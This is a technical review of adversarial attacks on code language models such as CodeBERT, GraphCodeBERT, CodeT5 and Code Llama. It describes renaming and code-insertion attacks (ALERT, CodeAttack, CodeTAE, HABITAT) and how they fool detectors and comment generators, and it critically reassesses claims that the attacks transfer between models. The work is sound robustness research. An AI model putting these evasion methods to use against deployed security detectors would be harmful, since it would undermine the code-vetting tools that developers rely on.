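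These copies might also explain part of the collapse of the other models. Using the same BLEU variant as Ahmad and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that the Transformer scored 45.51 on the full test set and 28.42 without the copies. These averages imply that it scored about 94 on the copied methods, reproducing their comments almost word for word. CodeNN, an LSTM generator tested in the same way, must have scored about 83 on them.

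A renamed copy no longer matches what the model memorized. If renaming only turned copied methods into ordinary ones, the Transformer's score would fall to about 28, close to its score of about 27 after random renaming. The similarity may be a coincidence, since renaming also hurts methods that have no copy. Programs made against the LSTM lowered the score to 19.10, so the loss of memorized matches cannot explain the whole drop, but it could explain up to two thirds of it. Repeating the cross-test on the 6,449 methods would show how much.

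### Transfer compared with Metropolis-Hastings renaming

Zhou and colleagues also compared ACCENT with an older attack, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), which treats renaming as a random walk. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) uses the same attack as its baseline and describes it as relying on the victim's predicted labels and confidence scores. At each step, MHM proposes a random new name for one variable. If *C* is the model's confidence in the correct label, MHM accepts the change with probability

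min(1, (1 − *C(x′)*) / (1 − *C(x)*))

The test always accepts a name that lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, and half the time accepts one that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. Occasionally accepting a bad step helps the walk escape dead ends. A comment generator has no single correct label, so the test needs a score for the whole sentence instead.

ACCENT's programs transferred better than those of the baselines. One plausible reason is that every step of an MHM walk depends on the exact output of one model, so the final program may depend on quirks that no other model has. ACCENT's ranking favors identifiers that matter to a second network, and these are more likely to matter to a third. If so, the separate LSTM improves the attack's transfer but also makes the matrix harder to interpret as evidence about the surrogate.

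### Hiding names during training

The paper's defence, masked training, hides identifiers from the model while it learns, so the model must rely more on operators, library calls and the order of statements to produce the right comment. Zhou and colleagues found that this made existing comment generators more robust to the attack. Any encoder-decoder can use the method, and it does not require new adversarial programs for each model.

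Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on later models in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, which shows the benefits and drawbacks of such training. They fine-tuned pretrained models to write comments from three versions of the same data: one with the original names, one with placeholders such as `var0`, and one with an equal mixture of the two. They tested each model on code with its original names, with placeholders, and with misleading names taken from an unrelated function. The scores are ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order.

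| Model and training data | Own names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, original names | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5, placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5, mixture | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| CodeBERT, original names | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT, placeholders | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT, mixture | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |

Training CodeT5 on code with placeholder names reduced the drop in its score under misleading names from 48% to 28%, but its score on normal code fell by almost two points. Training on a mixture of normal and placeholder code avoided that decline and helped about as much when names were uninformative, but it did little against misleading names. A model that has seen meaningful names during training seems to keep relying on them, even if it has also learned to work without them.

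Both experiments suggest that comment generators rely on names partly because names are rarely misleading in the training data. Names are also real evidence of what a function does, so a model that ignores them does worse on ordinary code.

### What has changed since 2021

The five generators predate the common use of pretrained code models for comment generation. Each learned from tens of thousands of examples, many of them copied, so the matrix does not show how a model trained on millions of files would respond. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) gives some idea, since it tested ACCENT and other attacks directly on pretrained models. It reports average success rates above 90% on three models that write comments. Choosing the new names at random was the most effective method on all three of the study's tasks, which is consistent with the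 large effect of random substitution in the 2021 data. According to the study, ACCENT renames each identifier only once, while another attack can rename the same one repeatedly.

Large language models depend on names too, though apparently less. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, misleading names lowered the scores of four pretrained models fine-tuned to write comments by 45% to 52%. The scores of four instruction-following models, including GPT-4o-mini, fell by 23% to 32%. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found the steepest decline in GPT-4o, which was among the strongest models on the original code.

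Access to a program's structure may help, depending on how the model uses it. In the ACCENT study, the graph network's performance fell sharply, as did that of the text-based models. In a test with random names for functions and variables, *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) reports a 15.2% drop for a text-only language model with 7 billion parameters and a 0.3% drop for one that also received a graph of the code. Another language model scored the comments, so these figures are not comparable with BLEU losses.

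Shen and colleagues also ran a test that amounts to transfer without a surrogate, because they did not search for names that would fool any model. They gave four models a function with its names replaced by those of another, randomly chosen function, and asked whether the correct description or the other function's description fitted it. With placeholders instead of names, three of the four chose correctly more than 98% of the time. With the borrowed names, those three fell to between 73% and 79%, and GPT-3.5-turbo fell to 52%, about chance. The borrowed names misled all four models because each had learned what those words usually mean in code.

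## CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5

CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are pretrained models of code. Developers fine-tune them for a task, such as detecting vulnerable functions, by continuing their training on labelled examples. The five comment generators, by contrast, were each trained from scratch. Models with similar pretraining have more in common, so one might expect adversarial programs to transfer between them more easily.

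Papers on these models often run three claims together:

- **Shared fragility:** an attacker who searches on each model separately can fool both.
- **Borrowed edits:** one model proposes the edits, and the attacker tests them on another.
- **Transfer:** a program found on one model also fools another.

### How the models are related

CodeBERT is a 12-layer model with the same architecture as RoBERTa, a language model for ordinary text. It was trained on CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions and English descriptions of them. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* describes how CodeBERT was trained to predict hidden tokens and to detect which tokens in a passage are replacements.

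GraphCodeBERT has the same architecture as CodeBERT but also learns from data flow, a graph of where each variable's value comes from. In the line `total = total + v`, the new value of `total` comes from its old value and from `v`. GraphCodeBERT's training keeps the task of predicting hidden tokens, drops the task of detecting replaced tokens, and adds two more: predicting the links in the data-flow graph and matching the graph's variables to their places in the code. Consistently renaming `total` to `largest` changes the text but not the links, so GraphCodeBERT has some information that renaming does not affect.

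CodeT5 has an encoder and a decoder, so it can generate code or text as well as classify programs. It is trained partly by recovering masked variable and function names. UniXcoder, a related model, is a single network built for both understanding and generating code, and its training includes syntax trees.

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT also split unfamiliar names by the same method, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict` in both. Tokenizer mismatch, which can weaken transfer, should therefore be smaller between these two models.

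### ALERT shows that both models are fragile

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* introduced ALERT, an attack that renames local variables and tries to make the new names look natural. In a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, the older attack MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT renamed it to `queue`. Both edits fooled a vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT.

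ALERT uses masked-token prediction to find replacement names for a variable. It hides the variable, uses the pretrained version of the model under attack to predict what could fill the gap, and keeps the 30 candidates whose vectors are closest to that of the original name. For example, if the target is a detector built on GraphCodeBERT, the candidate names are generated with GraphCodeBERT.

To decide which variable to rename first, ALERT replaces each occurrence with a marker for an unknown word and measures how far the detector's confidence in the correct label falls. If *M(c)* is the confidence on the program *c*, and *M(c₋ᵢ)* the confidence when position *i* is unknown, the importance of a variable is

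Σ ( *M(c)* − *M(c₋ᵢ)* )

summed over all positions *i* where the variable occurs. ALERT renames the most important variable to whichever candidate lowers the confidence most, then moves on to the next variable. If this fails, a genetic algorithm combines and mutates sets of renamings. The attack queries the target model at every stage.

The attack success rates below cover only programs with at least one local variable. Clone detection means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

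| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection (C) | 53.62% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection (Java) | 27.79% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution (Python) | 35.78% | 61.47% |

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are both fragile, but we can infer little about transfer from ALERT's success rates. If both models were right about the same programs, at least 30.57% of those programs in vulnerability detection must have been open to attack on both models, because the success rates of 53.62% and 76.95% add up to 130.57%. On the other two tasks, the rates add up to less than 100%, so the attack could have succeeded on entirely different programs for each model. Even where it succeeded on the same program, it may have needed different new names for each model. ALERT's designers did not test the adversarial programs made for one model on the other.

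GraphCodeBERT's use of data flow did not reliably protect it from adversarial programs. It was much harder to fool than CodeBERT on clone detection but much easier on the other two tasks.

Direct success rates also vary between studies. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reran ALERT on detectors trained on Devign, the same collection of C functions. The attack fooled CodeBERT 78.35% of the time, nearly 25 points more often than in the original study, and GraphCodeBERT 79.02% of the time, close to the original rate. A transfer rate should therefore be compared only with the direct rate from the same experiment, because differences in fine-tuning or settings could otherwise be mistaken for a loss in transfer.

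Later attacks have mostly improved success rates or efficiency while still relying on the model under attack. The search in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (RNNS, 2023) ends when the victim model makes a mistake or the variables run out. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports an average improvement of 33% over ALERT on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the victim's early layers to discard unpromising renamings, which saves 35% to 43% of the queries. HogVul combines renaming with structural changes, such as turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop, and fools detectors built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 between 89% and 98% of the time on Devign. The HogVul paper also has a "transferability"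 experiment, but the term there refers to testing the attack on an unseen dataset.

### CodeBERT as a source of edits

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) uses CodeBERT to propose edits against several models, including CodeT5 and GraphCodeBERT. The attack hides one token at a time and measures the change in the victim model's output scores to find the most influential tokens. CodeBERT then suggests 50 replacements for each of these tokens. The attack tries the suitable ones on the victim until the quality of the output falls by a set amount or the number of edits reaches a limit.

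The results for translating C# into Java are below. CodeBLEU measures how similar translated code is to a correct translation. The success rate is the share of programs whose translation quality fell by the set amount.

| Victim model | CodeBLEU before | CodeBLEU after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 73.99 | 61.72 | 89.3% |
| CodeBERT | 71.16 | 54.14 | 97.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 66.80 | 38.81 | 98% |

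CodeBERT supplied the candidate edits in every row, but the attack chose which to keep by their effect on each victim model, so the table does not show transfer. Jha and Reddy call CodeAttack "transferable" because it works on several tasks (translating, repairing and summarizing code) and in several programming languages. They do not test whether a program edited to fool CodeT5 also fools GraphCodeBERT. Wang and colleagues used CodeAttack as a baseline in code search and found that its edits carried over to other models, though less strongly than those of their own attack.

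The words CodeBERT suggested harmed GraphCodeBERT more than CodeBERT itself. This suggests that they don't work by exploiting quirks peculiar to CodeBERT, and that the choice of victim model matters more than the source of the words.

Many of the edited programs also do not preserve behaviour, so they are not adversarial programs in the strict sense. CodeAttack can replace keywords, operators and constants as well as names. In one example it changes the C# type `byte` to `bytes`, which is not a built-in type. Jha and Reddy had three annotators check 60 edited programs in each language, and the annotators judged 60% of the Java, 70% of the C# and 76.19% of the Python programs to be syntactically correct.

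Jha and Reddy suggest that GraphCodeBERT's loss is larger because CodeAttack disturbs the relations between variables that the model learned from data flow. Renaming a variable consistently would leave those relations intact, but replacing a single occurrence of its name would not. GraphCodeBERT may therefore be reacting to broken data flow, which is arguably what it should do.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as CodeBERT but was pretrained on ordinary text rather than code. When the models described PHP functions, CodeAttack lowered RoBERTa's BLEU score by 42%, from 19.06 to 10.98, and CodeBERT's by 45%, from 19.76 to 10.88. Pretraining on code therefore cannot be the main cause of this fragility. The models' shared architecture and fine-tuning task could each contribute.

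In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 by renaming variables, using the same search methods with names proposed by CodeBERT and with random strings such as `IXSfZ`. Averaged over four tasks, a greedy search succeeded 45.14% of the time with CodeBERT's names and 45.68% with random strings. The exception was clone detection, where the rates were 15.16% with CodeBERT's names and 3.72% with random strings. Using CodeBERT's names mainly made the edits less conspicuous. Three developers flagged at least 97% of the random names as abnormal, but fewer than 10% of CodeBERT's.

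An attacker who only wants to cause errors does not need a related model to supply the vocabulary for the edits, so if edits borrowed from one model also work on another, that is weak evidence that the two models share anything specific.

### Running one model's programs on another

Wen and colleagues also tested transfer between CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. They fine-tuned each model on four tasks: authorship attribution in Python, clone detection in Java, vulnerability detection in C, and code classification, which means identifying which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. They attacked each model with six search methods, then tested the programs that fooled it on the other two.

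The relative rate is the fooling rate Q/P, which counts only programs that fooled the surrogate. The absolute rate divides the same successes by the number of original programs classified correctly. Averaged over the tasks and models, the relative rate was between 24% and 33% depending on the attack, and the absolute rate was between 12% and 15%.

The table gives results for the genetic algorithm with names that CodeBERT proposed. Direct rates are averages over the four tasks, and transfer rates are averages over the tasks and the other two models.

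| Surrogate | Direct success | Relative transfer | Absolute transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 40.33% | 27% | 11% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 52.88% | 34% | 18% |
| CodeT5 | 54.63% | 24% | 14% |

The paper's chart labels each transfer rate with a model but does not indicate whether that model is the surrogate or the target. The table lists it as the surrogate because multiplying direct success by relative transfer then gives 10.9%, 18.0% and 13.1%, close to the reported absolute rates. If the labels referred to the target, the same calculation would give about 15%, 16% and 11%, much further from the reported rates.

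Some programs fooled more than one model in the family, but on average at least two thirds of the programs that fooled one model failed to fool another, despite the models' similar pretraining. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are the most closely related, but the rate between them is averaged with the rate to or from CodeT5, so the data cannot show whether a shared architecture makes transfer more likely.

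#### How much the surrogate contributed

Wen and colleagues did not run a matching control with random edits for transfer. Their closest baseline is a random search that renamed variables to random strings and repeatedly queried the model under attack. Averaged over the tasks, it fooled CodeBERT 16.03% of the time, GraphCodeBERT 20.73% and CodeT5 41.81%.

These figures are higher than a fair control would be, because each transferred program is tried only once. They still show that CodeT5 is an easy target in this experiment. Programs made on CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT are tested on CodeT5 and one harder model, while programs made on CodeT5 are tested only on the two harder models. This may be why CodeT5 looks like the worst surrogate, but it does not explain why programs made on GraphCodeBERT transferred better than those made on CodeBERT.

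CodeT5's fragility here also contradicts Jha and Reddy, who found it the most robust of their models and attributed this to its training to recover masked identifiers. The two studies used different tasks and edits, and Jha and Reddy's explanation may not hold beyond their experiment.

The effect of a random edit depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced function names with random words, without optimizing the words against any model, and tested GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder and PLBART. The models' scores for describing code fell by 24% to 31%, while their accuracy at vulnerability detection changed by less than 1.5 points. A transfer rate averaged over several tasks therefore needs a separate random-edit control for each task.

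#### Other problems with the averages

Wen and colleagues define a transferred program as one that deceives another model, but they do not state that this model must have classified the original program correctly. If they counted every wrong answer, mistakes the model already made on the original programs would inflate the transfer rates, especially on vulnerability detection, where the three models were only 62% to 64% accurate.

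Some of the rates are also based on very few programs. The authorship test set had 132 files, and CodeBERT classified 109 of them correctly. The genetic algorithm fooled it on 42 of those 109, so a single program changes the relative transfer rate on this task by more than two percentage points.

How the attacks rank depends on the denominator of the transfer rate. MHM had the best relative transfer rate, 33% on average, and Wen and colleagues conclude that it finds more general adversarial programs. But its absolute transfer rate was 13%, no better than that of most other attacks. MHM succeeded on the surrogate 38.0% of the time, compared with 45% to 49% for the other guided attacks, so it may have succeeded on the most fragile programs, which any model is more likely to get wrong. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that ACCENT's programs transferred better than MHM's between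 comment generators, since the two experiments measured different things.

CodeBERT generated the candidate names whichever model was under attack. Adversarial programs made on GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 therefore contain names that CodeBERT predicted from the context, and some of the transfer may come from this shared list. ACCENT's separate LSTM raises the same problem.

### A test that would separate the three claims

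A better experiment would use a single task on which all the models are accurate. Code classification is a good choice, because Wen and colleagues' three models were between 92% and 97% accurate on its 12,500 test programs. Even if their errors never overlapped, all three would have been right on at least 84% of the programs, or about 10,500. Using only programs that every model classifies correctly would exclude errors the models made before the attack and give each cell of the matrix the same denominator.

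The experimenter would fine-tune RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on this task, along with a second copy of CodeBERT that has a different random classifier initialization and training order. The second copy would show how much transfer to expect between models that differ only in the randomness of fine-tuning. If adversarial programs made on GraphCodeBERT fooled the first CodeBERT nearly as often as those made on the second copy, data flow would have made little difference to the weaknesses the models share.

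All attacks would choose new names from one fixed list, taken from real code rather than proposed by any of the models. For each program, the attacker would search on one surrogate, rename a set number of variables and submit the result once to every other model. The control would rename the same variables using random names from the same list and also submit the result once, so the attack and control would differ only in the surrogate's choice of names.

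The report should then include a table with a cell for each pair of models, giving the error rates for guided and random names, both over all the programs and over only those that fooled the surrogate. A measured rate of 30% has a standard error of about 7 points with 40 programs, 2.3 with 400 and 0.7 with 4,000. A standard error of 7 points is too large to separate most of the models in Wen and colleagues' averages.

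## Attacks built from a public encoder alone

Wen and colleagues tested transfer between CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 after fine-tuning every surrogate on the target's own task. Their attacker therefore knew the labels and could see when an edited program had fooled the surrogate. An attacker who has only a public encoder has neither advantage. CodeTAE and HABITAT are designed for this attacker. Both search for edits that move a program's vector away from its original position, aiming to change the prediction of a classifier the attacker has never seen.

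### Why moving the vector can change the answer

Write *E(x)* for the vector that the encoder produces for a program *x*. The attacker searches for an equivalent program *x′* that makes the distance

‖*E(x′)* − *E(x)*‖

as large as possible. This calculation needs no labels and no classifier.

Suppose the target's classifier is a simple one that multiplies the vector by a list of weights for each label, *w* · *E(x)*, and answers with the label that scores highest. Let *m* be the margin by which the correct label *y* beats some wrong label *z*. If an edit moves the vector by Δ, the wrong label overtakes the correct one when

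(*w_z* − *w_y*) · Δ > *m*

The left side can't exceed ‖*w_z* − *w_y*‖ · ‖Δ‖, so a very small move cannot change a confident answer. A large move can change it only if it points in a suitable direction, and the attacker measures only the distance.

Suppose each function has a vector of two numbers, and a detector calls a function defective whenever the first number is above 2. A function starts at (3, 1). One edit moves its vector to (3, 6), a distance of 5, and the detector still calls the function defective. Another edit moves the vector to (1.5, 1), a distance of only 1.5, and the detector now calls the function clean. An attacker who picks the edit that moves the vector farthest would therefore pick the one that fails.

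Edits to code probably move CodeBERT's vector along directions that the encoder uses to tell programs apart, and a classifier trained on those vectors is likely to use some of the same directions. Because the vectors have 768 numbers, a move in a random direction would be almost at right angles to the direction that changes the classifier's answer. A long move is also more likely to cross a boundary in an authorship classifier, which has a boundary between the true author and every other author, than in a defect detector, which has only one.

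The target's encoder may also differ from the one the attacker downloaded. If the developer freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier, the attacker's copy is exact. But developers usually fine-tune the encoder as well, which shifts its vectors in a way the attacker cannot see. Even an attacker who guesses the right encoder then relies on transfer from the public version to the fine-tuned one.

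### CodeTAE

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeTAE (Code Transfer learning Adversarial Example) in *Exploiting the Adversarial Example Vulnerability of Transfer Learning of Source Code*. Transfer learning here means fine-tuning a pretrained encoder for a new task. They argue that the attack is useful because earlier black-box methods needed either the target's dataset or its responses to queries, and both are hard or expensive to get.

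Yang and colleagues' survey sorts transfer attacks by how the surrogate's training data relate to the target's. The two datasets can be identical, different samples from the same distribution, or drawn from different distributions. Yang and colleagues call the last case the cross-domain setting. CodeTAE is a cross-domain attack, and they assume that its attacker doesn't know the target's task, model or training data and can't query the target.

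CodeTAE applies several kinds of semantics-preserving edit. A review by Chen and colleagues describes these as identifier substitutions and obfuscations, which are rewrites that make code harder to follow. A genetic algorithm generates the new identifiers by scoring candidates, keeping the best and recombining them, as in ALERT's fallback search. ALERT takes its scores from the victim's confidence, which CodeTAE's attacker can't see, so CodeTAE's scores have to come from the public encoder.

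The attack succeeded 30% to 80% of the time on three classification tasks "under the cross-domain cross-architecture setting", in which the surrogate and the target also had different architectures. Chen and colleagues list the tasks as authorship attribution, clone detection and defect detection, and the models as CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT have the same architecture, so a cross-architecture pair drawn from these three models must include CodeT5.

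These rates are surprisingly high. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, attackers with surrogates fine-tuned for the right task fooled the other models on average on only 12% to 15% of the programs those models had first got right. The edits may explain much of the difference, because Wen and colleagues only renamed variables, while CodeTAE also obfuscates the code. Heavy rewriting can cause errors without any guidance: in the SCAD experiments on authorship, applying every rewriting rule at once caused a misclassification 22.46% of the time. How much the surrogate contributes to CodeTAE's success depends on how often the same obfuscations, with names chosen at random, would fool the same targets.

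The range also covers three very different tasks. Random function names change the accuracy of vulnerability detectors by less than 1.5 points, so a 30% success rate on defect detection would be more informative about the surrogate than 30% on authorship, where predictions depend on surface style.

The survey places an older testing framework in the same cross-domain class. That framework applies ten everyday refactorings, such as renaming methods and parameters, and Chen and colleagues report that it lowered the performance of models built on code2vec, code2seq and CodeBERT by a little over 5% on average. Average performance loss and attack success rate are different measures, but the gap suggests that CodeTAE's edits are either much better chosen or much heavier than ordinary refactoring.

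Yang and colleagues also used CodeTAE's programs for adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a fixed set of adversarial programs with their correct labels. They report that this improved both robustness and accuracy on unedited code. Defences often reduce accuracy, as happened when Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5 on placeholder names only. CodeTAE's programs may work better because they act as extra training data. Edited programs keep the original's label, so a developer can make many of them without labelling new code.

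### How HABITAT searches

HABITAT (Li and Tang, November 2025) uses only the six insertions listed earlier, such as a dead branch or a comment. Because these insertions leave every existing token in place, the attack can't damage the data flow among the program's own variables, and it doesn't depend on finding a suitable name to replace.

HABITAT has to choose where to insert code and what to insert. It first scores the possible positions by how far a change there moves the program's embedding vector, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Li and Tang tried between 1 and 15 positions per program and settled on three, because more positions usually raised the success rate but made the edits conspicuous. On authorship files attacked through CodeBERT, insertions at three positions changed 28.3% of the tokens. Insertions at 15 positions changed 113%, so the attack added more code than the file originally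 held.

At each chosen position, HABITAT treats the six insertions as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, who has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are still mostly untested. HABITAT uses a standard rule called UCB1 (upper confidence bound), which picks the insertion *t* with the largest value of

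average reward of *t* + √(2 ln *N* / *n_t*)

where *N* is the number of tries so far and *n_t* is the number of those that used *t*. The square root is a bonus for insertions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after ten tries a dead branch has an average reward of 2.0 over five tries, and a comment has 1.5 from a single try. The dead branch scores 2.0 + 0.96 = 2.96 and the comment scores 1.5 + 2.15 = 3.65, so the comment goes next. About 30% of HABITAT's choices ignore the bandit and are random, which keeps the search from settling too early.

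The third part of HABITAT is a memory. After a successful attack on one model, HABITAT stores the important positions, the best insertion at each, and the rewards for all six insertions there. When it attacks a new model, it can start from the memories of two others. A second bandit, with one arm for each of those two models, learns which memory is more useful at each position. This is reasonable because the encoders did not all have the same weaknesses. For example, one kind of insertion made up 52.7% of the successful edits on UniXcoder, while CodeBERT's were spread fairly evenly over all six.

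Only a set of preferences carries over between models here, and the search then runs again on the new model. Even a large benefit from the memory would therefore not be transfer in the sense used for the earlier experiments.

### Whether HABITAT really works without feedback

Li and Tang write that HABITAT needs no access to the classifier. Their reward for applying the insertion *t* at position *p* is

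*r* = ‖*E(x)* − *E(x′)*‖ + [attack succeeded]

where *x′* is the program with the insertion. The first term needs only the encoder. The second is a bonus for a successful attack, presumably 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it requires someone to ask a classifier for its answer. The search that uses the memories also stops as soon as the attack succeeds, and before it starts, Li and Tang measure how well each source model's programs work against each target and use those rates as a starting point. An attacker with only a public encoder could do none of this.

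One could read the bonus as a convenience in the experiments that a real attacker would leave out. How much that would matter seems to depend on the task. In Li and Tang's tests with a single insertion point, the vectors of defect-detection programs moved by an average of 0.85 in CodeT5, 1.31 in CodeBERT and 5.17 in UniXcoder. If the reward uses the same distance, a bonus of 1 is larger than the average distance term for CodeT5. On authorship attribution, the distances were between 130 and 352, so a bonus of 1 would make little difference. HABITAT's widest margin over random insertion was also for CodeT5 on defect detection.

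The distances raise a second doubt. The public CodeBERT has one fixed set of weights, but insertions at three positions moved its vectors by an average of 221 on authorship files and 2.07 on C functions. The authorship edits were larger in proportion to the program, but hardly enough to explain a hundredfold difference. Li and Tang may have computed the vectors differently for the two tasks. Or they may have taken the vectors from the encoders after fine-tuning, in which case the search used the target's own encoder and the attacker had access to much more than the public model.

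An earlier attack, DIP, uses the target's labels more explicitly. According to Chen and colleagues, it uses the public CodeBERT to find vulnerable positions in a program, searches a code repository for the snippets least similar to the program, and inserts a statement from one of them, wrapped in an unused variable. The survey by Yang and colleagues classes DIP as a query-based attack because it queries the target repeatedly until the label changes. If HABITAT also queries the target to decide when to stop, its attacker has about the same access as DIP's.

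### Success rates on three encoders

Li and Tang attacked classifiers built on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, one model at a time and without memories from the others. The table compares HABITAT's attack success rates with those of the random-insertion control and of CodeTAE, which Li and Tang reran.

| Task and model | CodeTAE, rerun | Random insertion | HABITAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 11.24% | 15.96% | 25.53% |
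| Authorship, CodeT5 | 5.88% | 15.00% | 22.55% |
| Authorship, UniXcoder | 15.38% | 19.78% | 29.67% |
| Authorship, average | 10.83% | 16.88% | 25.92% |
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 5.86% | 3.35% | 10.46% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 17.65% | 19.25% | 40.64% |
| Defect detection, UniXcoder | 8.23% | 12.03% | 19.62% |
| Defect detection, average | 10.58% | 11.54% | 23.57% |

HABITAT beat random insertion on every model in both tasks. The gain averaged 9 points on authorship and 12 on defect detection, though most of the defect detection gain came from CodeT5. The authorship percentages are consistent with samples of only 90 to 100 programs per model, so each program changes the result by about one point, and a gain of 9 or 10 points on one model is only somewhat larger than chance could produce. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because all six comparisons favour HABITAT.

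The same small numbers make the rates unstable. In the tests that varied the number of positions, HABITAT with three positions fooled CodeBERT on 32.98% of authorship files, compared with 25.53% in the main comparison. The difference is about seven programs, nearly as large as the average gain over random insertion.

Another problem is that the defect detectors have low accuracy. Some of their correct classifications are lucky guesses near the decision boundary, which almost any change to the code can flip. This would raise the success rates of all the attacks, including random insertion, and an attacker could learn little from those rates about a detector accurate enough to deploy.

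### Why the CodeTAE rerun came out so low

When Li and Tang reran CodeTAE, it succeeded about 11% of the time on both tasks, less often than random insertion. Its best rate in the rerun was 17.65%, well below the 30% to 80% that Yang and colleagues reported. The rerun also looks like the easier test, since Li and Tang attacked one model at a time, while the original rates were for surrogates and targets with different architectures.

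Edit size probably explains part of the gap. When Li and Tang allowed HABITAT 15 positions instead of three, its success rate on authorship rose to 41% on CodeBERT, 51% on UniXcoder and 58% on CodeT5, all within CodeTAE's published range. If the original CodeTAE made heavy edits and the rerun made light ones, the two sets of results would not conflict.

CodeTAE could have lost even to random insertion because it had fewer attempts. An attack that optimizes distance on the encoder submits only one finished program, while the random version may have tried new combinations until one worked. If tries were independent, a 1.8% success rate per try would grow to about 17% over ten tries. HABITAT's search stops at the first success, and its random version differs mainly in leaving out the bandit, so the random version may well have kept the retries.

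A third possibility is that maximizing the distance works badly on these targets. The edit that most changes the public encoder's output need not move the fine-tuned encoder's output in a useful direction, as in the example with two numbers, and a random edit might do as well. This would weaken the case for attacks from a public encoder in general, including HABITAT, whose search uses the same distance. HABITAT's better results might then come more from its success bonus and stopping rule than from the encoder.

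The implementations may also differ. On authorship, the CodeTAE rerun's rate for CodeBERT is consistent with 10 successes among 89 programs, while HABITAT's is consistent with 24 among 94, so the two attacks do not seem to have been tested on exactly the same programs. Because the CodeTAE rerun does worse than chance, it is a poor baseline, and HABITAT's lead of 13 to 15 points over it is much weaker evidence than HABITAT's lead over random insertion.

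### Memories from other models

Of HABITAT's parts, the memory should give the most evidence about shared weaknesses, since it helps only if insertions that worked on one model tend to work on another. Li and Tang tested the memory on defect detection with eight settings of the exploration rate, which controls how readily the search departs from its best guess. The averages are below.

| Target | No memory | Memories from both other models | Change in points |
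|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12.45% | 12.50% | +0.05 |
| CodeT5 | 41.68% | 42.18% | +0.50 |
| UniXcoder | 20.57% | 19.94% | −0.63 |

The memories made no measurable difference on this task. The success rates are consistent with totals of 239, 187 and 158 programs for the three models, so the changes amount to about a tenth of a program for CodeBERT, one program gained for CodeT5 and one lost for UniXcoder. Changing only the exploration rate moved CodeBERT's result between 10.46% and 14.64%.

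Memories from one other model were no better, and on CodeT5 they lowered the success rate, by 4.34 points with UniXcoder's memory. Li and Tang also tried a fuller memory that recorded failed attacks as well as successful ones. They conclude that it improves transfer. It did raise the success rate on CodeBERT by about 0.4 points, but on CodeT5 it lowered the rate by 7.86 points with CodeBERT's memory and by 11.93 points with UniXcoder's.

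Authorship attribution looks more promising, with peaks of 35% to 36% on CodeBERT, about 32% on CodeT5 and 34% to 35% on UniXcoder, all above the rates without memory. However, these are the best results from several settings, and the best of eight noisy results is usually higher than a typical one. Li and Tang also contradict themselves about the cause, writing both that two memories consistently outperform one and that a single memory often does better than two on this same task.

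The memories might fail because they are organized by position, and Li and Tang themselves found that the models' rankings of positions were almost unrelated.

### The 64% success rate against Code Llama

The best-known claim about HABITAT is that programs crafted on the older encoders succeed up to 64% of the time against large language models for code. Li and Tang took the edited programs from the attacks on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder and tested them on Code Llama 7B, StarCoder and StarCoder2-3B, all released in 2023 or early 2024.

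| Task and surrogate | Code Llama 7B | StarCoder | StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 16.84% | 9.47% | 15.79% |
| Authorship, CodeT5 | 41.58% | 9.90% | 6.93% |
| Authorship, UniXcoder | 28.41% | 6.72% | 7.95% |
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 57.74% | 5.86% | 23.43% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 55.61% | 9.09% | 25.67% |
| Defect detection, UniXcoder | 64.56% | 3.16% | 15.82% |

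Li and Tang showed each of these models the original program and the edited one together and asked whether the two were functionally equivalent, rather than asking who wrote a file or whether a function was defective. They told the models to ignore code that never runs, unused functions and variables, and comments, and they counted an attack as successful when the model answered that the programs were not equivalent. The surrogate's error, by contrast, was a wrong label for a single program. Transfer requires the same edit to cause an error on the same question, so the 64.56% is not a transfer rate.

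#### The formula and the figures

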